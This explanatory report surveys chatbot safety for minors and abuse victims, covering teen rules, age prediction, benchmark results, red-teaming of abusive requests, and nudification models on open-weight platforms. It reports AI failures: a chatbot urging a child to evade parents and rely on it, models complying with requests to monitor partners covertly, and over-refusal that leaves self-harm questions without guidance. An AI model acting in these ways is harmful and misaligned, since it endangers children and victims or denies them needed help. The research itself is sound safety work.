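Character.AI, a service where people create characters and chat with them, drew widespread criticism after the death of Sewell Setzer, a teenage user. His family sued the company in October 2024. The same day, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicide and psychosis, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*.

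Lawsuits contain allegations, and teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress, so these cases can't show how often a chatbot made things worse. The conversations are more useful to a developer because they show whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm, missed a warning or directed the teenager to help.

Emotional dependence is harder to see in a single reply. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated child wrote that their parents had taken away their phone after discovering a friendship with a chatbot. One model replied that the child could still reach it on other devices and that it would be waiting. The reply contained nothing sexual or violent, but it encouraged the child to get around the parents and rely on the chatbot.

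The qualities that make companion chatbots appealing may add to this risk. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 language models and found that those scoring higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age appropriateness. The correlation was moderate (−0.48) and doesn't show that interactivity causes the problem.

### Rules for users under 18

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says the model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. It should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe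 behaviour secret. If a teenager is in imminent danger, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI has also released safety policies for teenagers that outside developers can use.

A developer can apply such rules through training or through a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation). *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) shows how the training can work. A model answers children's questions, a second model scores the answers against a rubric based on developmental psychology, and software revises the answers using the second model's feedback. The researchers then train a model on the revised answers.

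Mock and colleagues tested the system prompt approach. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions by varying how a simulated teenager behaved. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another scored the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. About half used a system prompt that was based on OpenAI's principles and stated that the user was between 13 and 17.

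| What the chatbot had to handle | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Requests for help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and the rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm stayed close to 75%. To follow a rule about suicide risk, the model first has to recognise that a vague remark is a warning.

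Models often failed even when they recognised the risk. Mock and colleagues used software to examine the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When the reasoning identified a risk but left out some of the necessary steps, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 14% when it included every step. Models that deliberately skipped a step usually did so because the teenager had already refused help. Rules for how chatbots respond to young users should therefore cover what to do after a teenager refuses help, such as asking whether they are safe now and suggesting a different person to talk to.

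The overall failure rates exaggerate the risk in any one conversation, because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. Chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9% of the criteria in conversations where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it. The drop in failures on emotional dependence also overstates the improvement, because many replies went only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it.

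### Companion features and long conversations

Some companies have removed companion features for teenagers instead of relying on the model to follow rules. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended character chats for users under 18. Until the ban took effect on 25 November, it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually, as Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers can still use characters to make videos and stories. Reducing access gradually is sensible because a teenager who depends on a character may be distressed to lose it overnight.

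In October 2025, Meta announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that it would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters and see more about how their teenagers use AI. The Associated Press (2025) reported that parents could not turn off Meta's general AI assistant. In January 2026, Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it developed a version for them. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the new characters will stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies.

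Other developers set different age limits. In 2025, Anthropic's terms allowed only adults to use its Claude app, while Google began letting parents give children under 13 supervised access to its Gemini app. An adults-only rule avoids the need for a teenage version, but any teenager who gets past it talks to a chatbot designed for adults.

Removing a feature doesn't depend on software recognising a harmful conversation, an advantage that limiting the edit button on X would also have had. But it also takes away harmless uses, such as practising a language with a fictional character.

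OpenAI kept open-ended conversation for teenagers and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Reminders may shorten a session, but they don't make replies safer, and the tests suggest that replies get worse when young users push back or ask follow-up questions. When Mock and colleagues' simulated teenagers pushed back against a chatbot's limits, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness. With the system prompt, the increases were 4.0 and 9.9 points. In Arif and colleagues' tests, follow-up questions from simulated children aged 7 to 11 lowered the quality of replies by up to 0.96 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

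Developers should test whether a refusal holds when a user asks again, pleads or rephrases the request. They could also have software review the whole conversation at intervals, which would catch gradual drift that a check of only the latest message would miss.

### Working out who is a child

All these protections require the service to know which users are children. Arif and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They wrote 500 questions a child might ask, such as whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy, and put them to 13 models in three ways. Some versions gave no sign that the user was a child, some included a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and some came with an instruction stating that the user was aged 7 to 11.

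Without any sign of the user's age, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5. Hints about age raised scores by an average of 0.89 points, and stating the age raised them by 1.67 points, to above 3.8 for every model. The models could already give much better answers to children but usually didn't until someone told them the user's age.

Asking users for their date of birth is the simplest form of age assurance, but a child can lie. Character.AI therefore combines its own tools with those of outside companies. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the company's plans for checking ages. Meta uses AI to find suspected teenagers and apply its protections to them even if they claim to be adults.

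OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. If the account appears to belong to a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, depictions of self-harm and dangerous viral challenges. The same restrictions apply when there is too little information to estimate age. Adults can remove them by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

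OpenAI gives no error rates, so consider an invented service with 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its software detects 90% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults:

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 flagged users are adults, even though the software is right about 90% of users in each group. In general, if m is the share of users who are minors, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged users who are minors is

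md / [md + (1 − m)f]

If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the same software would find 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 adults.

The company can find more minors by flagging users on weaker evidence. Identifying 98 of the 100 minors might mean wrongly flagging 270 of the 900 adults, or 30%. This would be acceptable if adults still found the version for teenagers useful and could easily correct the mistake. It would be much worse if that version refused to discuss sex, drugs or violence at all.

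The correction step makes mistakes too. Suppose 60 of the 90 misjudged adults take a selfie and regain full access, while the other 30 don't want to share a picture of their face. If 40 of the detected minors also take a selfie and the check wrongly passes a tenth of them, four more minors get the adult version, for a total of 14. A company that reports only the accuracy of its prediction model would leave out these four minors and 30 adults.

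Age prediction also affects the privacy of people who are never flagged, because the software has to analyse everyone's habits to find the minors. Selfies and identity documents are even more sensitive. A service can reduce the risk by having the outside company that checks them report only whether the user is an adult and then delete the picture.

Chatbots that refuse too much can also leave young people without help. A 15-year-old may need to ask about contraception, an eating disorder or sexual abuse, and may have no trusted adult to ask. OpenAI's restrictions mostly concern graphic content and role-play, and its *Model Spec* permits sex education, so its rules need not prevent these conversations. But models can refuse more than the rules require. In Arif and colleagues' test, 84% of replies to questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, even when nothing in the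 prompt indicated that the user was a child.

### Comparing models

Early tests for children focused on whether chatbots refused harmful requests. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) distinguished children aged 7 to 12 from teenagers, but Krishna-Kumar and colleagues point out that its 200 prompts came from existing tests designed around adults. *CAREBench* covers situations in which harm may be only beginning. Its 500 prompts include messages from children confiding in a chatbot and from people seeking help to manipulate, impersonate or locate a child.

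Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested seven models and found failure rates from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, did much better. The best model almost never failed on several kinds of malicious request, but it failed on 26% of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist. A model with a low average failure rate can therefore still be weak in the conversations that matter most to a distressed child.

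Three language models scored the replies, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, supplied 70% of the combined score, which could favour models from the same company. The scores agreed with parents' judgements about as well as two parents agreed with each other. But that agreement was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences between models mean little.

A model can also do well on this test by being unhelpful. A program that answered every prompt with the same one-line refusal passed 99.9% of the time. Arif and colleagues' test is a useful complement because it marks down a refusal that leaves the child without guidance.

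Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Arif and colleagues found that replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi, especially for some smaller models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models in Chinese and found unsafe replies even from those with the best overall scores.

Most of these tests reach the model through an interface for software developers. Teenagers use a finished product, which may add filters, age prediction and messages to parents. Researchers can test that product by opening accounts with a teenager's age. For its 2025 report *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. It then repeated its prompts on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 replies harmful, but this larger run used the developer interface, and the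 testing predates OpenAI's principles for teenagers. A better test would send the same conversations many times through teenage accounts, adult accounts and the developer interface, then compare the failure rates to show how much protection the product adds to the model.

### Parents and other routes to help

OpenAI lets parents set hours when their teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off its memory of earlier conversations, and get a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress. ChatGPT also displays local helplines. A notification could bring help quickly to a teenager who is hiding thoughts of suicide. It could also expose a teenager to punishment, for instance if the distress is about a parent's violence or a sexual orientation the family rejects. Services need to tell teenagers in advance what their parents may learn, or some will stop asking for help.

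Chatbots can make the same mistake in their replies. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter told the child to talk to a parent or family member without warning them not to choose the person causing the harm. Only 31% clearly suggested someone outside the situation, such as a teacher. The sample is small, but the error could send a child back to an abuser. Advising a child to talk to a trusted adult is safe only if the chatbot also helps the child think of an adult who is not part of the harm.

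### Answers to women facing abuse

Women abused by a partner face a similar problem, because the danger often comes from someone who shares their home, devices and accounts. Technology-facilitated abuse means using technology to stalk, monitor, harass or control another person. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get rid of a tracker her husband has hidden in her car. Telling her to remove it would answer her question, but removing it would alert him, and she might lose evidence. The chatbot would do better to first ask whether she is in immediate danger and whether he can see her phone, then suggest photographing the tracker and making a plan with a domestic violence advocate before she touches it.

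*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give this kind of answer. The researchers put questions from research and online forums to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They instructed the two general models to prioritise the victim's safety. Of 268 replies, experts judged 86% to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

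*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models through their free websites. It put 50 questions, drawn from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the survivor chatbots Ruth and HopeChat. Of the 250 replies, 19.6% contained guidance that could increase the danger or destroy evidence.

The two studies counted different things, so this lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models were safer. Prakash and colleagues counted replies that left out an important warning, such as the risk that an abuser will become more violent when he loses access to an account. Tabassum and colleagues counted replies that recommended a damaging step. A reply that left out a warning but recommended nothing damaging would count in the first study and not in the second.

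Women would not necessarily get safer advice elsewhere. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance in 17.3% of relevant web pages from a Google search and in four of 30 relevant Reddit threads. The difference in this rate between chatbots and web pages is small enough to be due to chance. But the three general chatbots gave concrete instructions in 46% to 88% of replies, compared with 11% of relevant web pages. Concrete instructions are helpful when the advice is good, but they also make bad advice easier to follow.

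For image abuse, Prakash and colleagues found that chatbots often failed to mention StopNCII.org or explain how to remove pictures from search results. The chatbots sometimes advised victims of online harassment to change their passwords, which does nothing about a video that an ex-partner has already posted. Tabassum and colleagues also found weak answers about manipulated images, but this topic made up only 1.2% of the forum's posts, so their 50 questions probably included just one or two about it, too few to compare chatbots reliably on image abuse. Developers could fix the most obvious omissions now by making sure the model can name the main removal services and explain when each one applies.

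### Specialised chatbots and survivors' judgement

A chatbot built for survivors is not necessarily better than a general one. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, but Tabassum and colleagues judged that 44% of its replies did not properly account for the risks, the highest share of the five systems. More than half of HopeChat's replies gave no substantive technical guidance, and it declined questions about stalking that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. General chatbots made other mistakes. When asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition, and only then addressed the woman's safety.

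Survivors may not be able to tell which advice is dangerous. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate how confident they would feel following the replies. Aimee received the highest ratings, although experts had judged its replies unsafe most often. Training a model mainly on users' approval could therefore make it more reassuring without making it safer.

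The survivors did notice problems that experts might underestimate. They raised the fear of retaliation 72 times and described replies as overwhelming 71 times. One reply from Ruth was 692 words long. A frightened person needs the safest step first, with the option to ask for more. Tabassum and colleagues recommend giving advice in stages, starting with reversible steps that an abuser is unlikely to notice. A service could also warn users that someone with access to their device may be able to read the conversation.

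Some women describe abuse without recognising it. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, gave four models 475 posts from a relationship forum, changing only the genders of the people involved. When the victim was a woman and her partner a man, the models identified partner violence in between 16% and 32% of the posts, depending on the model. One chatbot could therefore tell a woman that her relationship is violent when another would not. All four models identified violence less often when the genders were reversed. The study can't show which model was closest to the truth, because no experts had judged the posts.

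None of these studies tracked what women did with the advice or whether they became safer. Tabassum and colleagues also drew their questions from a single English-language forum, which leaves out women who can't safely post online.

### When the user is the abuser

A chatbot can also help someone to threaten, monitor or manipulate a partner. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six models to write messages justifying digital abuse, including image abuse, covert tracking, harassment and threats. Each model received 1,600 prompts in December 2025. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of them, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6%.

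The two stricter models, Claude and ChatGPT, failed more often when a request targeted a partner than when it targeted a stranger. Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests aimed at a spouse or live-in partner and one of 320 aimed at a stranger. ChatGPT complied with 19.1% of requests aimed at a long-term partner and 3.4% of those aimed at a stranger.

To check that the relationship caused the difference, Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for words such as "my wife" or "a stranger". Mentioning a partner made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to comply and Claude 10.8 times as likely. The researchers chose many prompts of kinds that had already got past the models, so these ratios shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. They are still strong evidence of a bias, which is dangerous because a partner usually has more opportunity than a stranger to carry out the abuse.

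Claude complied most often with requests about covert monitoring. Prakash and colleagues note that parental control apps can do much the same things as software for spying on a partner, and that chatbots often recommend these apps as legitimate. The two uses differ in whose device is monitored, whether that person is an adult, and whether they know and agree. A chatbot should therefore ask about these before giving any help, and refuse to help anyone secretly monitor another adult, whatever their relationship.

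Chatbots for survivors need this protection too, because an abuser can pose as a victim. Prakash and colleagues report that the chatbots Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers. That figure appears to come from only about six questions per chatbot, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

When Lyu and colleagues added a short statement that the system would assess the request under the European Union's directive on violence against women, all six models in their study refused almost every prompt. A company could put a similar instruction in its system prompt. However, the study used only abusive requests, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would block victims who quote a threat or ask how a partner might be tracking them. Developers should test it on both kinds of request before relying on it.

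Correcting a model after it had complied had much less effect. Both stricter models accepted the criticism within the same conversation, but when the researchers repeated the successful prompts in new conversations a week later, Claude complied with all 54 and ChatGPT with 140 of 142. The criticism remained in the earlier conversations and had not changed the models' weights.

### Red-teaming for gender-based violence

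Specialists in violence against women can find failures that a company's engineers would not think to test for. The Berkman Klein Center's *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* (2023) presents work by Rumman Chowdhury, who calls this violence the "testbed and origination point" for new methods of harassment. UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) is a playbook meant to let people without technical training run such tests. It draws on exercises by UNESCO and the organisation Humane Intelligence that showed how generative AI can enable gender-based violence.

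UNESCO uses these exercises to illustrate harms, so they don't provide failure rates for comparing chatbots. But if an advocate notices that a chatbot excuses surveillance within a marriage, the developer can write hundreds of paired requests that differ only in the relationship and run them on every new version. The developer can also add genuine questions from victims to check that the chatbot still answers them.

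## Releasing model weights and hosting modified models

Developers can test a model after fine-tuning to estimate how much effort it would take to restore an ability they removed. They then have to decide whether to publish the weights. A company can quickly change a hosted service after a mistake, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

### What stops working after release

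Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a classifier that blocked sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these measures were no real obstacle to misuse. Users could switch off the classifier, and the company couldn't see who was breaking the licence or user agreement. The beta test came early enough to help, but there is no report that testers looked for intimate images of real people.

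A licence still gives the developer grounds to act against a business that openly sells a nudification service built on its model, and gives hosting platforms a reason to remove modified versions. It does very little to stop one person working offline.

Published weights can also become more dangerous over time. At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made images of celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the launch, a new personalisation technique appeared that needed only three to five pictures of a person. Anyone with a few photographs online became a possible target, and Stability AI couldn't add a defence to the copies already in circulation. A developer therefore has to allow for future techniques before releasing weights.

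### The case for publishing

Kamachee and colleagues credit open models with spreading power beyond a few companies and making safety research possible, and they don't claim that these models do more harm than good. In research on image abuse, for example, most concept erasure experiments used Stable Diffusion because researchers could change its weights, and Fontana and colleagues used an open model to find abusive images on Grok. A hotline can adapt an open model and run it on its own computers to detect abuse images without sending them to a company. Illustrators can keep a version that suits their work even if the developer raises its prices or closes.

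Keeping the weights closed doesn't make a model safe either, as the Grok incident showed. But few of the benefits of openness require a model that can undress people in photos. Most illustrators and researchers could work with weights from which the developer had removed as much sexual content as possible, although people who make lawful erotic art would lose something. Kamachee and colleagues therefore call for developers to safeguard open models, not for a ban on publishing them. That is reasonable for most models, but harder to defend when a model could generate CSAM and its developer can't practically retrain or edit it. For this reason, Thorn advises against releasing such a model's weights at all.

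### Staged release

A developer can also release a model gradually. It might start with a small group of testers, then open a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune the model through that service, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems it finds. At each stage the developer sees real requests, which may differ from those its own testers thought of. If customers keep trying to fine-tune sexual content into the model, the developer can strengthen the model's defences while it still has the only copy.

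Staged release can miss misuse because people who know a hosted service records their requests may wait for the weights. A trial that finds little misuse is therefore poor evidence of how people will use the model offline, and the developer still has to attack the model with the filters removed. The developer should also decide beforehand which results would stop it from releasing the weights. Otherwise, the stages will only delay publication.

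Running a service costs money, too. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be a heavier burden for academics and small developers than for large companies. A university group could begin by sharing the weights with a few vetted researchers, but any of those researchers could leak them.

### Ten popular video models

To examine what developers do in practice, Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open video models, using a threshold of more than 10,000 downloads from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They counted search results for each family on Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models, separating sexual from non-sexual results.

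Two model families, one from Alibaba and one from Stability AI, made up 86% of the results in sexual forums on Reddit but only 40% in general forums. On Civitai, Alibaba's family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the other videos, so its dominance among sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity.

The study identifies four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is consistent only for Alibaba's, which had a larger share of sexual results than of other results on all three measures: models on Reddit, models on Civitai and its archive, and videos on Civitai. Stability AI's family was over-represented among sexual results on Reddit but not among sexual models on Civitai. The other two were each over-represented on only one measure.

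The researchers also read the technical reports and licences for all ten families and wrote to the developers, but only one replied. The table shows how many of the ten addressed each subject.

| Subject | In the report or licence | Only by email |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 1, in a single sentence | 1 |
| Unlearning or protection against tampering | 0 | 0 |
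| Testing for sexual content | 1 | 1 |
| Testing after fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Prohibiting non-consensual intimate images | 5 | 0 |

Half the models have a licence that forbids the abuse, which takes the developer almost no effort to add, but only one has a published account of tests for sexual content. Some developers may have done more than they documented, and the researchers read only documents in English.

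What a report omits is also a poor guide to how people use the model. One developer reported nothing on any of these subjects, yet its model made up 14% of the non-sexual results for models on Civitai and the archive and less than 1% of the sexual ones. Alibaba reported a filter, but its model family had the largest share of sexual results. A single sentence saying that a developer filtered its data is therefore almost useless to anyone choosing or hosting a model. A useful report would give the filter's cut-off, the share of data it removed, and the number of queries to success (Q) before and after fine-tuning.

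### From base model to nudification tool

Most people who use a nudification tool never handle a model's weights. Ding and colleagues describe a chain that starts with a training dataset and a base model. Other people modify the model, and someone builds a website or app around the result, where the customer only has to upload a photograph.

Image-abuse tools used to involve fewer parties. An undressing app from 2019 ran on a small model that its makers had trained only on pictures of women, so it couldn't produce images of men. Large open models now give people who modify them a much better starting point. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting particular people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

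Some people are paid to modify models. Civitai lets users offer a "bounty" for a model or picture they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA add-on file. The average reward was around six dollars, and any number of people could use the resulting file afterwards.

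Of the 323 bounties that asked for a real person's likeness, 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but that number is weak evidence of how people used the results. An add-on that reproduces an actress's face looks harmless on its own, but people can load it into a model tuned for pornography. Most of the celebrity add-ons discussed in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had file names or descriptions that showed their makers intended this combination.

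The finished tools rely on ordinary internet businesses. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google provided sign-in for 53. Another investigation found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women or put them in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though many may have wanted them for other purposes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

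Customers do much of the advertising for commercial nudification tools. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) covers posts from June to November 2025 on an anonymous message board and six Reddit forums. Two-thirds of the 3,683 Reddit submissions that mentioned a commercial nudification tool included a referral link, which can earn the poster credits or commission. In October, one company gave itself the right to cancel these rewards. Mentions of its tool then dropped, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits.

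Ding and colleagues know of no study that establishes which base models nudification apps run on, because the apps advertise "AI" without naming the model. Nobody can therefore say how many of these apps would work less well if a particular developer improved its safeguards.

### What hosting platforms can do

Many people modify models, but they share the results mostly through a few platforms. These platforms can remove modified models that the original model's developer can no longer control.

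Hosting platforms first need a rule that moderators can apply to a model. Hugging Face forbids sexual content created without consent, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that its policy doesn't explicitly forbid models of real people, so moderators have to work out what each model is for. Civitai now bans any model that reproduces a real person's likeness, which is much easier to enforce. But this ban also removes satirical models, such as those of Vladimir Putin, and models that people make of themselves.

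An exception for people who consent would be hard to administer. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties in which users said the person was themselves or their spouse. In one, the user mentioned a wife only after others questioned the request. A platform allowing such models would have to confirm consent with the person pictured, not just the uploader.

The next step is to check uploads. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for words that often appear in the names of abusive models and found over 29,000 results. A suspicious name doesn't prove that a model is abusive, so the search is better for deciding what to review first than for counting abuse. To check files with neutral names, which the search misses, a platform could load each add-on into a standard model, generate a few ordinary portraits without sexual prompts, and see whether the same recognisable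 face keeps appearing. This test still wouldn't distinguish a private individual from an invented character with a consistent face, and it would take a lot of computing on a site like Hugging Face, which hosts over 2.9 million models.

Platforms can also keep cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of the models they ban. Civitai already identifies every file by its hash, so it could share the hashes of deleted models with other platforms, which could block exact copies automatically. As with images, a small change to the file prevents a match. But people who re-upload thousands of files may not bother to change each one, and platforms can add the hashes of altered versions as they find them.

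Hugging Face has even more control over its "Spaces", demonstration pages where visitors use a model through their browser. The models run on the company's infrastructure, so it could check requests and pictures as the operator of any hosted generator can. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the prompts or the uploaded pictures. When they asked nine leading image-editing models to undress an AI-generated person, seven complied with a plain request.

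The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. No platform-wide filter stopped these requests from reaching the researchers.

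Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. Someone whose request fails may rephrase it several times, and each version would count as a new submission. People looking for an editor without safeguards may try every new one, while someone who wants to remove a background can stay with a familiar tool. The experiment shows that people bring sexual requests to ordinary-looking editors, but not that three-quarters of all image editing on Hugging Face is sexual.

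In a letter that July, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review and approval an image-editing Space had to pass before the public could use it. A sensible minimum would be to require working input and output checks on any Space that edits photographs of people, and to test those checks before the Space goes live.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

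Civitai tightened its rules in steps, and in August 2024 it prohibited bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued, and some were still on the site when they wrote their paper in 2026. Enforcement had been uneven before the ban too. Civitai had a standard notice telling users that only non-sexual images of a real person were allowed, but it was missing from ten of the 24 openly sexual bounties for real people.

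Pressure from payment companies had more effect. It led Civitai to stop people earning money from content depicting real people and to make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site still lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May 2025. That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment companies and new legislation. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual images, "at least temporarily".

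Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site. But it had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. Users organised an archive, wrote software to copy models in bulk, and by July had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. They gave the files names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find its copy. 404 Media located the copies by entering the researchers' list of deleted models into that website, which Hugging Face could also have done.

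Hugging Face was slow to act. Transformer found that a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress had been on the site for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of web addresses, the company removed some of the models but left others up and didn't ban the main uploaders. Transformer's follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of those uploaders still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Removing files but leaving the accounts open lets the same people upload them again.

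The known copies amount to about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Users were still adding more in July and probably saved the most popular models first, so the deletions probably reduced access by less than nine-tenths. But people now had to know about the archive to find a model, whereas before, anyone could search for a celebrity's name on a site with millions of visitors.

Medeiros and colleagues looked for signs that the trade had moved elsewhere. Mentions of models, add-ons and other resources on the message board rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. But their data begin in June, after the ban, so it is unclear whether mentions were more common that summer than before the ban. Over the whole period, posters mentioned file-sharing services more than twice as often as model-hosting sites, but there is no pre-ban figure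 for this comparison either.

The ban therefore very probably reduced the number of these models that people could easily find. No published evidence shows whether it reduced the number of images made with them. Someone who has downloaded an add-on can make any number of images with it, even after the original is deleted.

### Whether safeguards come too late

Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against weakening new models, partly because small obstacles to online piracy changed what casual users did. The argument is that unsafe models are already on thousands of computers, so weakening the next one would take something from lawful users while people who want to abuse others could keep using the models they already have.

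The strength of the argument depends on whether older models can adequately substitute for new ones. For still images of adults, they largely can. Open models have been able to produce convincing nudity for years, and filtering a new model doesn't remove them. When Stability AI filtered sexual content from Stable Diffusion 2, people who wanted that content could go back to version 1.

Video is different because quality is still improving quickly, so people who want a convincing clip have a reason to switch to newer models. The search results give mixed support for this. Among sexual video models on Civitai and its archive, Alibaba's 2025 family had 62% of the results and Stability AI's 2023 family had 8%. In the sexual Reddit forums, however, Stability AI's family was slightly ahead, with 46% against 40% for Alibaba's. Older models have had longer to accumulate posts, so these figures may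 understate how far people have switched to newer ones.

The effort of using a model also seems to matter. In the message board data, users asked others to make an image for them 17,702 times, and only 62 of those requests received a reply with a picture or a tool. Some people may have got what they wanted in private, and the software that sorted the posts made a fair number of mistakes. But these users could in principle have downloaded a free model, so the thousands of requests suggest that many lacked the skill or patience to use one.

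Some users learn to make the images over time. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had started out only discussing or asking, and 40 of those had been in contact with more experienced users who gave instructions. Removing guides and add-ons from well-known platforms would slow this learning, even though the models would remain available.

The best counterargument is that commercial nudification tools have already removed the effort. Their customers don't need to install anything, so a safeguard in a new open model affects them only if the tool's maker wanted to use that model. Nobody knows which models these tools run on, so the size of the effect is unknown. For these customers, action by app stores, payment companies and web hosts is likely to matter sooner than anything a model developer does.

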